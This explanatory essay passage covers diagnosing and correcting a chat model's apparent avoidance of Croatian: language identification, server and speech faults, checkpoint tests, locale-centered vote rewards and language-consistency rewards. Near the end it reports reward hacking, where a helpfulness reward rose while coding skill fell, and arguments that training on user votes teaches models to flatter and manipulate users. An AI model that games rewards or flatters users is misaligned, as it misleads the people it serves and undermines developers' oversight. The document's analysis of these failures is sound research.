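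Researchers still use the benchmark, as in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), and have added other measures. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) proposes an entropy-based score as an alternative to pass or fail. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures confusion by line, by whole answer and by token, which is a word or part of a word. It identifies a token's language from its Unicode characters. This method can distinguish Croatian from Russian, but not most Croatian words from English ones.

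*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) also counts characters from the wrong script. GPT-5-Chat put stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of its answers and stray Latin ones in 0.67%. The figures for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were 2.3% and 5.1%. This test treats Latin letters as errors, so it doesn't suit Croatian, which is written in the Latin alphabet.

Testers also have to decide how to treat English words in an otherwise Croatian answer. *TLPO* reports results once ignoring English and once counting it as an error. Ignoring English is reasonable for a few technical terms, but it would also hide a complete switch to English.

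### Telling Croatian from its neighbors

All of these tests depend on identifying the language correctly, which is difficult for Croatian. *FastSpell* (Bañón, Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well fastText labels sentences. It used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of "Croatian" labels that are right with the share of Croatian sentences that get the label. FastText scored 0.56 for Croatian, 0.57 for Serbian and 0.42 for Bosnian. Merging these languages and Montenegrin into one group raised the score to 0.92. The researchers' own program, which adds a spell checker, scored 0.98 for the group but only 0.54 for Croatian.

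A developer looking for a switch to English should therefore merge the four languages, since for that purpose it doesn't matter if the program mistakes a Croatian answer for Bosnian. But merging would hide a drift from Croatian into Serbian.

The newer identifier in *OpenLID-v3* does better, but not well enough to measure such a drift directly. In a test on sentences from parliamentary debates, it recognized 79% of the Croatian ones and mislabeled 13% of the Serbian and Bosnian ones as Croatian. At those rates, if a model always answered in perfect Croatian, the identifier would label 79% of its answers as Croatian. If a fifth of the answers changed to Serbian, that share would fall to about 66%, a drop of 13 points instead of 20.

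Some of the errors come from ordinary Croatian. Serbian forms the future tense with the word *da*, which also means "that" in Croatian, and the identifier sometimes labeled Croatian sentences with several uses of *da* as Serbian. Older speakers also caused errors by using words from Serbo-Croatian, the former shared standard. These words appeared in 36% of sampled Croatian sentences that the identifier had labeled Bosnian. About a fifth of all sampled errors involved sentences with nothing to show which language they were in, so even a native speaker might not have been able to label them.

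To detect a drift into Serbian, it may be better to count a few clear signs, such as Cyrillic letters or *mleko* instead of *mlijeko*, and have Croatian readers check a sample.

Language degradation needs a different measurement. *LinguaMap* (2026) scores an answer's language separately from its correctness, but neither score measures whether the Croatian is clumsy. Developers often have another model judge the writing, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives reasons for caution. In one comparison it reviews, agreement between model judges and people averaged 0.49 when they chose between two answers and 0.31 when they rated single answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was especially low for some Indian languages, including Bengali.

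A safer test would show Croatian readers the old and new models' answers to the same prompt, without telling them which is which. It should use only prompts that both models answered in Croatian. Otherwise, if the new model answers hard questions in English and easy ones in Croatian, averaging over its remaining Croatian answers would make its Croatian writing look better than it is.

### Ruling out faults outside the model

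No results from the tests below are public for the Croatian case. The first test would use a fixed set of Croatian prompts, typed into new conversations with memory, custom instructions and web search turned off. If the model then answers in Croatian, the cause may be something the app adds to the conversation.

Text in another language within the prompt is one possible cause. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant text before factual questions. When that text was a full paragraph of English, five models declined to answer 81% to almost 100% of the time. A Croatian user who pastes in an English article could see something similar and might reasonably conclude that the model no longer answers Croatians.

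Testers also need to keep the model's settings fixed, because a company could change the language of some answers by changing those settings, without any new training. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. In the Cohere study, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the share of Command R answers without stray English words from 97% to 87%, averaged over six languages in non-Latin scripts. Compressing the larger Command R+ to four-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run, also made language confusion worse.

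Voice mode adds a speech recognition system, which can also get the language wrong. In 2024, ChatGPT replied in Welsh to people in Britain who had spoken to it in English. According to Business Insider's *ChatGPT appears to be getting confused again*, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that the cause was Whisper, its speech recognition system. AOL's *ChatGPT responds to English queries in Welsh* reports that OpenAI advised users to change the speech setting from "auto-detect" to English. In *ChatGPT continues to spontaneously switch to Welsh language*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user noticed that the transcript showed their English question accurately translated into Welsh, so the chat model had received the question in Welsh and was right to answer in Welsh.

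OpenAI's research paper on Whisper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), suggests where the mistake came from. Whisper's training data had 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than for French or Spanish, but most of it was English speech with English captions that a language identifier had mislabeled. Whisper could have learned from these examples to mistake some English speech for Welsh. If it mistook Croatian speech for Serbian in the same way, a Croatian speaker could get a reply in Cyrillic. Typing the same question would show whether speech recognition caused the problem.

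The servers that run a model can fail as well. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers, some of them in what Business Insider called "Spanglish". OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to a performance optimization that produced wrong results on some configurations of its graphics processors. The model chooses a number to stand for each word, and the bug made it choose slightly wrong numbers. OpenAI's report doesn't mention mixed languages, but wrong numbers could easily produce them. ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours after OpenAI began investigating.

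A similar fault affected Claude, Anthropic's chat model, in August 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a server error that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. Another of the three faults sent requests to the wrong servers, and it affected some users much more than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. If a company handled most Croatian traffic in one data center, a fault there could look like a change in how the model treats Croatians.

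Server faults usually start and stop suddenly, and the same model gives normal answers on unaffected machines. A fault the model has learned lasts until the company retrains or replaces the model, although new instructions may hide it.

### Finding out which requests fail

If testers can reproduce the fault in the model, they can next find out which requests trigger it by varying the language of the prompt, the language it asks for and the country of the account. Outsiders can run these tests too.

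| When Croatian fails | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only when the prompt is in Croatian, in any country | The model has learned to treat Croatian prompts differently |
| Whenever an answer should be in Croatian, even if the prompt is in English | Training penalized Croatian answers, or the model has lost some of its Croatian |
| Only for accounts set to Croatia | A setting, hidden instruction or experiment in the app |
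| Only in voice mode | Speech recognition |

If the fault depended on the account's country, that would be evidence against the downvoting explanation. Votes from Croatia may have shaped the training, but a trained model can respond to a user's country only if something in its input reveals it. A Croatian speaker in Vienna who types the same prompt as someone in Zagreb should therefore get the same fault.

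Serbian and Bosnian prompts are also worth testing. Both languages are so similar to Croatian that training against Croatian would probably affect them too, even if Serbs and Bosnians had voted as leniently as everyone else. If the model avoided only Croatian, votes could still be the cause, but it would be harder to explain why the training hadn't affected the other two languages.

### Dating the shift

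Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can find when the language shift appeared by running the same prompts on several of them. With 1,000 checkpoints, about ten tests are enough if the shift appeared once and stayed, because each test halves the remaining range.

Comparing just two checkpoints can help locate the cause. In the Cohere study, the base version of Llama 2 70B passed the line test 98.5% of the time on six languages, including Arabic and Korean, but the chat version passed only 6% of the time, so the damage must have happened after pretraining. Outsiders can also compare releases. Llama 3 70B averaged 46% across all 15 languages and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 99%, so Meta had largely fixed the problem by the later release. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found the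 same improvement between the 8-billion-parameter versions.

If the model started failing in Croatian only after reward training, the developer should look at the rewards. If it started after supervised fine-tuning, the cause could be a filter that kept only upvoted answers, or something unrelated to votes. *CC-Tuning* (2025) describes an earlier training method meant to transfer knowledge from well-resourced languages to others. That method's training examples often paired a question in one language with an answer in another, and the resulting models frequently switched out of the prompt's language. A developer who trained a model on many Croatian questions with English answers might get the same result.

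Smaller training steps can also change a model's language. Unlearning is training that makes a model forget particular information. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports that after unlearning with English data alone, Alibaba's Qwen2 gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever language the question was in. Llama 2, built mainly around English, didn't change its language. Someone who saw only the resulting Qwen2 model might have blamed Chinese users or Chinese training data, though the immediate cause was unlearning with English data.

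Knowing when a model's behavior changed narrows down the possible causes, but it doesn't identify the cause if developers made several changes at once, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

### Following a habit back to a reward

OpenAI has documented how it traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a particular reward. The investigation began in November 2025, after the release of GPT‑5.1, when users complained that the model was too familiar with them and staff looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked to include them in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

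After mentions rose again with GPT‑5.4, staff broke the count down by personality setting, which pointed to the optional "Nerdy" personality. According to OpenAI's figures, Nerdy answers contained on average about 78 times as many mentions as other answers. Simply counting English replies by prompt language would have exposed a Croatian fault in the same way.

The breakdown linked the goblins to a personality but didn't show how they got there. Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They looked at the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and the Nerdy reward stood out. They also tracked the words during training and found the habit spreading to answers without the Nerdy prompt.

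OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT‑5.5 had started training too early to benefit from these changes, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit for that model in Codex. While filtering, staff found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter for English replies to Croatian prompts would also need to keep legitimate examples, because some users ask for a translation into English.

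There is good evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions, but OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model with only that reward removed. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which shows that the personality's prompt was producing them but doesn't quite show that the reward had trained the model to produce them.

A developer could examine a vote-based reward model in the same way. For a Croatian prompt, it would score a Croatian answer and an English translation of that answer, and then do the same with the prompt in English. Suppose the average scores were:

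| | Croatian answer | English answer |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian prompt | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| English prompt | −0.3 | 1.4 |

The Croatian answer scores 0.7 points lower than the English one after a Croatian prompt and 1.7 points lower after an English prompt. The average of the two gaps, 1.2, is the penalty for answering in Croatian. Half the difference between them, 0.5, is the bonus for matching the language of the prompt. The bonus is smaller than the penalty, so this reward would favor English replies even to Croatian prompts. With the formula for the best policy and β = 0.2, the gap of 0.7 would raise the share of English replies to these prompts from 1% to 25%.

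The developer needs all four combinations of prompt language and answer language. Translating each prompt together with its answer, as Zhou and colleagues did, gives only the 0.2 and the 1.4, and the gap between them could come entirely from the prompt. The developer should also start half of the pairs from Croatian originals and half from English ones, since a translated answer may read worse than the original.

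If the English answers scored higher, the reward model could have pushed the chat model away from Croatian during training. The developer could then train a second reward model without the votes and repeat the test, which takes much less compute than retraining the chat model. If the Croatian answers scored higher, the vote-based reward probably didn't cause the avoidance, but training directly on old votes or filtering for upvoted answers could still have damaged the model's Croatian.

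### Retraining with different votes

The most convincing test is to retrain the chat model with the votes changed or removed and everything else the same. If the model still avoids Croatian when trained without votes, the votes weren't necessary for the fault. If it recovers, the votes contributed, but not necessarily because Croatians voted more strictly. A vote reward can also weaken the influence of the main reward, as one helped to do in April 2025, which could harm the model's Croatian even if every country had voted alike.

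To test whether the difference between countries matters, the developer can shuffle the votes at random across all answers and locales. Every country then has roughly the same downvote rate, and the votes still have the same weight in training. If the model's use of Croatian recovers, something about the real Croatian votes caused the shift. But shuffling also removes the information about which answers users disliked, so it can't show whether the cause was the number of downvotes or which answers received them.

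A more careful version removes only the excess downvotes. In the earlier example, 55% of votes on Croatian answers were thumbs-up, compared with 80% on English ones. Deleting about 69% of the Croatian downvotes at random raises the Croatian share to 80% as well, while leaving the remaining votes on their original answers. If the model then goes back to answering in Croatian, the gap in downvote rates was probably the cause.

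The developer could also run the experiment in reverse, on a language with no problem. If 80% of the votes on Czech answers were thumbs-up, changing 31% of those to thumbs-down at random would lower the share to 55%, the same as Croatian, without changing the answers themselves. If a model trained on these votes began to avoid Czech, that would show that strict voting alone can cause the fault.

Training runs vary by chance, so each version would need several runs, which is expensive with a model the size of ChatGPT's. A small model would be much cheaper, but votes might not affect it in the same way. Outsiders could run the Czech experiment on an open model with simulated votes, because the experiment doesn't require data from OpenAI or Croatian users.

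## Correcting for locale without hiding bad answers

If tests like these blamed the gap in downvote rates, the developer could subtract the gap before training. Statisticians call this centering. The developer counts a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, and replaces each vote v with

v′ = v − (average vote in the same locale)

In the earlier example, 80% of votes on English answers and 55% of votes on Croatian answers were thumbs-up. Suppose for now that each language has its own locale. An English thumbs-up then counts as 0.20 and a thumbs-down as −0.80, while a Croatian thumbs-up counts as 0.45 and a thumbs-down as −0.55. Both languages now average zero, but the ranking within Croatian stays the same. Two Croatian answers with 70% and 40% thumbs-up now average 0.15 and −0.15, still 0.30 apart.

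If the reward model predicts votes with a logistic formula, the developer can add an intercept for each locale instead:

P(thumbs-up) = σ(r(x, y) + a_locale)

The intercept a accounts for the locale's strictness, and only r serves as the reward. With an intercept of 0 for English and logit(0.55) − logit(0.80) = −1.186 for Croatian, a typical answer in either language gets a reward of 1.386. The developer should calculate the intercepts from the raw rates and fix them before training. If the reward model learned a and r together, the confounding would return, because r depends on the text and can vary with the answer's language.

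Centering can block two of the three routes from strict votes to bad Croatian. Centered votes have the same average in both languages, so they don't teach a reward model to score an answer lower for being in Croatian. In KTO, the developer can weight each vote by the size of its centered value. A hundred Croatian votes, 55 up and 45 down, then give 55 × 0.45 = 24.75 units of push up and 45 × 0.55 = 24.75 down, and the English votes balance in the same way. Centering doesn't fix a filter, because it doesn't change which answers got a thumbs-up. The developer can instead give Croatian a fixed share of the examples, for instance by keeping 1,000 of the 5,500 upvoted Croatian answers.

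Grouping the votes by locale alone is risky, though. Suppose half of the votes in the Croatian locale come from chats in English, where 80% are thumbs-up, and half from chats in Croatian, where 55% are. The locale's average is 67.5%, so after centering, the English chats average +0.125 and the Croatian ones −0.125, which still leaves them 25 points apart. Grouping by both locale and prompt language removes this gap. But the developer mustn't also group by the language of the answer, because English replies to Croatian prompts would then form their own group, which would average zero after centering even if nearly everyone had downvoted them.

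The developer needs to center the votes before training the reward model, even if the chat model's training method also centers rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, uses a method that samples 16 answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. This removes any penalty that all 16 answers share, but not a language penalty that applies to only some of them. If 15 equally good answers are in Croatian and one is in English, and the reward model slightly favors English, the English answer gets √15 ≈ 3.9 and each Croatian answer gets about −0.26. These values don't depend on the size of the original gap, so a tiny language penalty has the same effect as a large one. The effect is weaker in practice because real answers also differ in quality.

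When Zhou and colleagues gave each language its own offset, the gap in acceptance rates between languages shrank by 60.9% on average. Part of the gap remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because particular answers scored unusually high or low in particular languages. The offset also depends on identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi text in English, a standard tool labeled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. With the wrong cutoff, the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%. The same problem would arise for Croatian even without mixed text, since language identifiers confuse it with Bosnian and Serbian.

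### When the downvotes are deserved

Centering removes the whole gap, whatever caused it. Suppose half of the gap comes from Croatian users voting more strictly and half from worse Croatian answers. After centering, the average Croatian answer looks as good as the average English one, so a developer who watched only the centered votes could not tell that the Croatian answers needed work. If those answers got even worse, recalculating the average would hide that decline too.

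Subtracting only the half of the gap that comes from strictness would leave a gap of 0.593 in the reward. If the reward model tied that remaining gap to the answer's language, English replies to Croatian prompts would rise from 1% to 16% at β = 0.2. Where Croatian answers are worse, training should improve them rather than reward the model for switching to English. Reward training does this by comparing Croatian answers with one another, and centering doesn't change those comparisons.

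Filtering is an exception, because if most of the Croatian answers are clumsy, a fixed Croatian quota will fill the training data with them. The developer would probably do better to pay for fewer but well-written examples.

In reward training, the best way to correct for locale without hiding bad answers is to center the reward within each locale but keep the raw downvote rate as an alarm. When the alarm goes off, native speakers can rate a sample of answers without seeing the votes or knowing which model wrote them.

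These readers may be just as strict as the voters, so asking them for marks out of five could repeat the original problem. The developer could instead have professional writers answer the same prompts, and ask the readers whether the writer's answer or the model's is better. If Croatian readers prefer the writer's answer 70% of the time and English readers only 50%, the model's Croatian is probably worse than its English. Strictness can't explain the difference, because a strict reader is equally strict with both answers. The test assumes that the Croatian and English writers are equally good.

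Blind readers can also disagree with an automatic score. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems in Swahili. It got 79.2% right, against 68.0% for GPT‑4o under the same strict rules on answer format. Yet in a small blind comparison, readers preferred GPT‑4o's answers overall. There were only two readers, both co-authors of the paper, because it's hard to find people who know both the language and the mathematics. One was based in Kenya and the other in Tanzania, and Swahili usage differs somewhat between the two countries. Croatian readers who can judge an answer about tax law or programming may be nearly as hard to find.

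### How many votes a correction needs

Both the alarm and the correction depend on a downvote rate that the developer has to estimate. If the true rate is p and there are n independent votes, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a downvote rate of 45%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 votes and 0.5 points with 10,000. The 95% range, about two standard errors either way, runs from 35% to 55% with 100 votes and from 44% to 46% with 10,000. An alarm that compares two weeks is less precise. With 100 votes in each week, the rate could change by 14 points through chance alone, or by 1.4 points with 10,000.

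Votes from the same person aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Suppose 500 people cast 20 votes each, and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.2. Their 10,000 votes give as much information as about 2,100 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from one percentage point to two.

A correction based on too few votes can itself create a language penalty. With 100 votes, the Croatian intercept could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction. If the error worked against Croatian and the reward model learned it as an effect of the answer's language, the share of replies in English would rise from 1% to about 7% at β = 0.2.

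Statisticians often deal with small groups by shrinkage, which pulls a group's estimate toward the overall average. The group's own estimate gets the weight

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much the groups really differ and V is the squared standard error. If locales typically differ by 10 points, 100 votes give Croatia a weight of 0.80. An observed thumbs-up share of 55% and an overall share of 80% then combine to 60%. The correction is less erratic, but it leaves 5 points of the gap in place. Croatia would get nearly its full correction with 10,000 votes, so shrinkage protects small languages least.

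Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this method to individuals rather than countries, using ratings from 0 to 100 by 1,394 participants in a study that recruited people from 75 countries. For each person, he estimated an offset (how high they rate in general) and a slope (how strongly their ratings respond to a better answer). The correction reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.58%. It didn't change which of two answers the model ranked higher for the same person, because a correction with a positive slope preserves their order.

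Centering by locale is harder to justify because a person's region didn't reliably predict their offset or slope. Neither did age, education, politics or fluency in English. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. If the same held for ChatGPT's users, most differences in strictness would be between individuals rather than between countries, and a country's high downvote rate would more likely come from who votes or from worse answers. But these were study participants using a 100-point scale, and we can't conclude anything specific about Croatia from the result.

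Correcting each voter separately would avoid guessing their voting habits from their country, but few users vote often enough. Raj's correction made predictions worse for people with about three ratings and started to help at five. A user who reacts to one message in a thousand, the rate Han and colleagues saw for hearts, would need to send about 5,000 messages to reach five ratings. Raj's method also assumes ratings on a continuous scale, while a thumbs vote has only two values. The method barely improved predictions on a dataset of ordered preference categories.

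### Comparing answers side by side

The developer could avoid the correction by collecting paired comparisons instead. Even a strict user has to prefer one answer, so differences in strictness between countries would mostly not affect the reward model. OpenAI already looks at users' side-by-side preferences when it tests a new model.

Pairs take more work to collect than votes, because the model has to write two answers and the user has to read both. Suppose a developer shows two answers for one in every 1,000 Croatian prompts, and half of the users make a choice. A million prompts would then produce 500 pairs. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs. At a million Croatian prompts a month, collecting that many would take 11 years. Croatian might not need that many, since preference training in other languages often carries over.

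DeepSeek had one of its own models compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, instead of waiting for users to rate them. It kept only pairs with a clear difference. This is much cheaper, but a model can miss what a user would notice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at English conversations in which a revision that used the user's feedback had fixed the problem and a revision without it had not. A strong model preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had. Models are unlikely to judge better in Croatian.

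Paired comparisons hide bad answers in the same way as centering. If both Croatian answers are clumsy, one still wins. A developer who switched entirely to pairs would still need the raw downvote rate, or some other measure of how good the winning answers are.

### Making the reward model ignore language

Developers have long had to stop reward models from favoring long answers. DeepSeek made sure that the preferred and rejected answers in its 66,000 pairs had similar lengths overall, so that length was a poor predictor of which answer was preferred. A developer could treat language the same way by reweighting the votes so that Croatian and English answers have the same share of thumbs-up. The developer could also penalize the reward model during training whenever its scores depended on the answer's language.

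The analogy with length breaks down because language isn't irrelevant. A reward model that ignored it completely would give a good English reply to a Croatian prompt the same score as an equally good Croatian one. The earlier example of a faulty reward model had a penalty of 1.2 points for answering in Croatian and a bonus of 0.5 for matching the prompt's language. Here is how much higher or lower it would score a Croatian answer than its English translation:

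| Reward model | After a Croatian prompt | After an English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Ignores language completely | 0 | 0 |
| Without the penalty, but with the bonus | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Ignoring language removes the pressure to switch to English, but it also removes the incentive to reply in the prompt's language. If the model's English answers earned 0.5 points more because they were better written, English replies to Croatian prompts would rise from 1% to 11% at β = 0.2. With the bonus for matching the prompt's language still in place, they would stay at 1%. The models that researchers rewarded for correct math answers drifted into English in much the same way.

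So the developer should remove only the penalty. That requires examples of answers in the wrong language, which real votes rarely provide. The developer can make these examples by translating good Croatian answers into English and labeling the translations as bad, unless the user asked for English.

Ignoring language could cause a different problem for Croatian and Serbian. Croatian users may downvote an answer because it uses the Serbian *mleko* instead of the Croatian *mlijeko*. Those downvotes are useful, but a reward model trained to treat the two languages alike would have trouble learning from them.

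### Rewarding the right language

Rather than remove a penalty, a developer can add a reward for using the right language. DeepSeek did this because an earlier version of its model mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning. Its language-consistency reward is

number of reasoning words in the target language / total number of reasoning words

DeepSeek added this language reward directly to the other rewards. To measure its effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The language of the reasoning became steadily less consistent during training without the reward, but consistency stayed stable when it was included. Math performance was comparable with the reward, and coding got slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the drop in coding performance because people found the reasoning easier to read.

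For a chat model that avoids Croatian, the developer would apply the reward to the reply itself. The reward could counter the switch to English whatever the cause, but only if it's large enough. Suppose an all-Croatian reply earns 1 point and an all-English one earns 0. This would reduce the gap in favor of English from 1.186 points in the earlier example to 0.186. At β = 0.2, the share of English replies would fall from 79% to about 2.5%. But at β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, almost every reply would still be in English under the formula for the best policy. A language reward slightly smaller than the original gap may therefore appear to work in one training run and fail in another with a smaller β.

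Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, gave their model a reward of −1 if its reasoning or answer contained any language other than the question's. Otherwise, the reward was 0 for a wrong answer and between 1 and 2 for a correct one, depending on how closely the model's reasoning followed its own reasoning in English. A wrong answer in the right language therefore scored higher than a correct answer in the wrong one. One of their starting models used the right language throughout in only 21% of its responses, averaged over ten languages. Prompting it to use the right language raised this to 31%, and training raised it to nearly 100%. In ordinary chat, however, this reward would penalize a Croatian answer for quoting an English sentence the user had asked about.

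The loss of accuracy varies widely. In the worst case, reported by Hwang and colleagues and reviewed by Lundin and colleagues, a model trained with a reward for the right language kept to Swahili, but its accuracy on Swahili math problems fell from 14.0% to between 2.1% and 3.7%. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that forcing a model to reason in the question's language made it considerably less accurate. On German questions, the unconstrained model mixed German and English and reached correct solutions, while the constrained model reasoned only in German and made logical errors. *LANG* (2026) reports that one prompting method raised a small model's consistency from 23.3% to 85.1%, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy. *LANG*'s training method, which gives the model hints in its working language, achieved near-perfect consistency and reduced this trade-off.

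Most of this loss in performance seems to come from making the model reason in a language it knows less well. Developers can avoid much of it by letting the model reason in English and applying the language reward only to the reply, so a Croatian user would still get a Croatian reply. According to Lundin and colleagues, the language reward for the medical model CURE-Med applies only to the final answer, with a weight of 0.30 against 0.65 for correctness.

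Training one model with a language reward doesn't guarantee that smaller models trained on its answers will keep to the right language. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on examples from R1's training process. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that the smallest kept to English and Chinese but not to several other languages. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the same model used the right language in 91% of its responses to English questions but in fewer than 1% of its responses to Japanese, Korean, Thai and Arabic questions.

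The reward also doesn't prevent language degradation, since a clumsy Croatian sentence gets the same reward as a good one. If it counts Serbian words as Croatian, it won't discourage those either. A developer that relied on it alone could report near-perfect language fidelity while Croatian users kept pressing thumbs-down.

### Whether to train on votes at all

The most drastic remedy is to use votes only for assessment. Votes then can't affect the model's training in any way, and the developer can still use the raw downvote rate as a warning sign. Losing this training data mainly hurts small languages, where votes are easy to collect but paid raters are scarce.

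Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued after the April 2025 update that training on user feedback would inevitably cause more failures of the same kind. Reinforcement learning tends to find shortcuts to whatever it rewards, and when the reward comes from users, the shortcut is to manipulate them. Shear thinks a shortcut does little harm when the reward comes from a math test, because the worst result is an unsound answer that passes.

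The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to stop using thumbs votes as a reward and use them only for assessment. He expects rewarding votes to cause problems besides flattery whenever the answer that suits a typical user differs from the one with the best average results. An answer that slightly pleases 95 people and seriously harms five can get 95% thumbs-up, because a vote doesn't record how much is at stake. Using votes only for assessment is safer but still risky because, as Mowshowitz points out, tests based on them also favor flattery.

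OpenAI defends the vote reward as "often useful". It argues that a broader set of rewards produces better models, and that a flaw in one reward isn't a reason to discard it because every reward has quirks. The company took responsibility for interpreting feedback correctly and promised to block releases over behavior problems even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some users try new models early and give feedback directly.

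Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results support OpenAI's view that users notice things other checks miss, but the results concern written comments rather than thumbs votes. A developer could use such comments to find and fix faults in the model's Croatian without using votes as a reward.

A developer could also keep the vote reward but use it only near the end of training. DeepSeek did this with its preference-based rewards, using them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. Those preferences, however, came from a model rather than from users.

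Shear's objection would still apply even if a developer corrected perfectly for locale. Centering removes differences between countries, but it doesn't remove preferences that voters everywhere share. If Croatian and American users both give flattering answers more thumbs-up than frank ones, a model trained on centered votes will still learn to flatter them.
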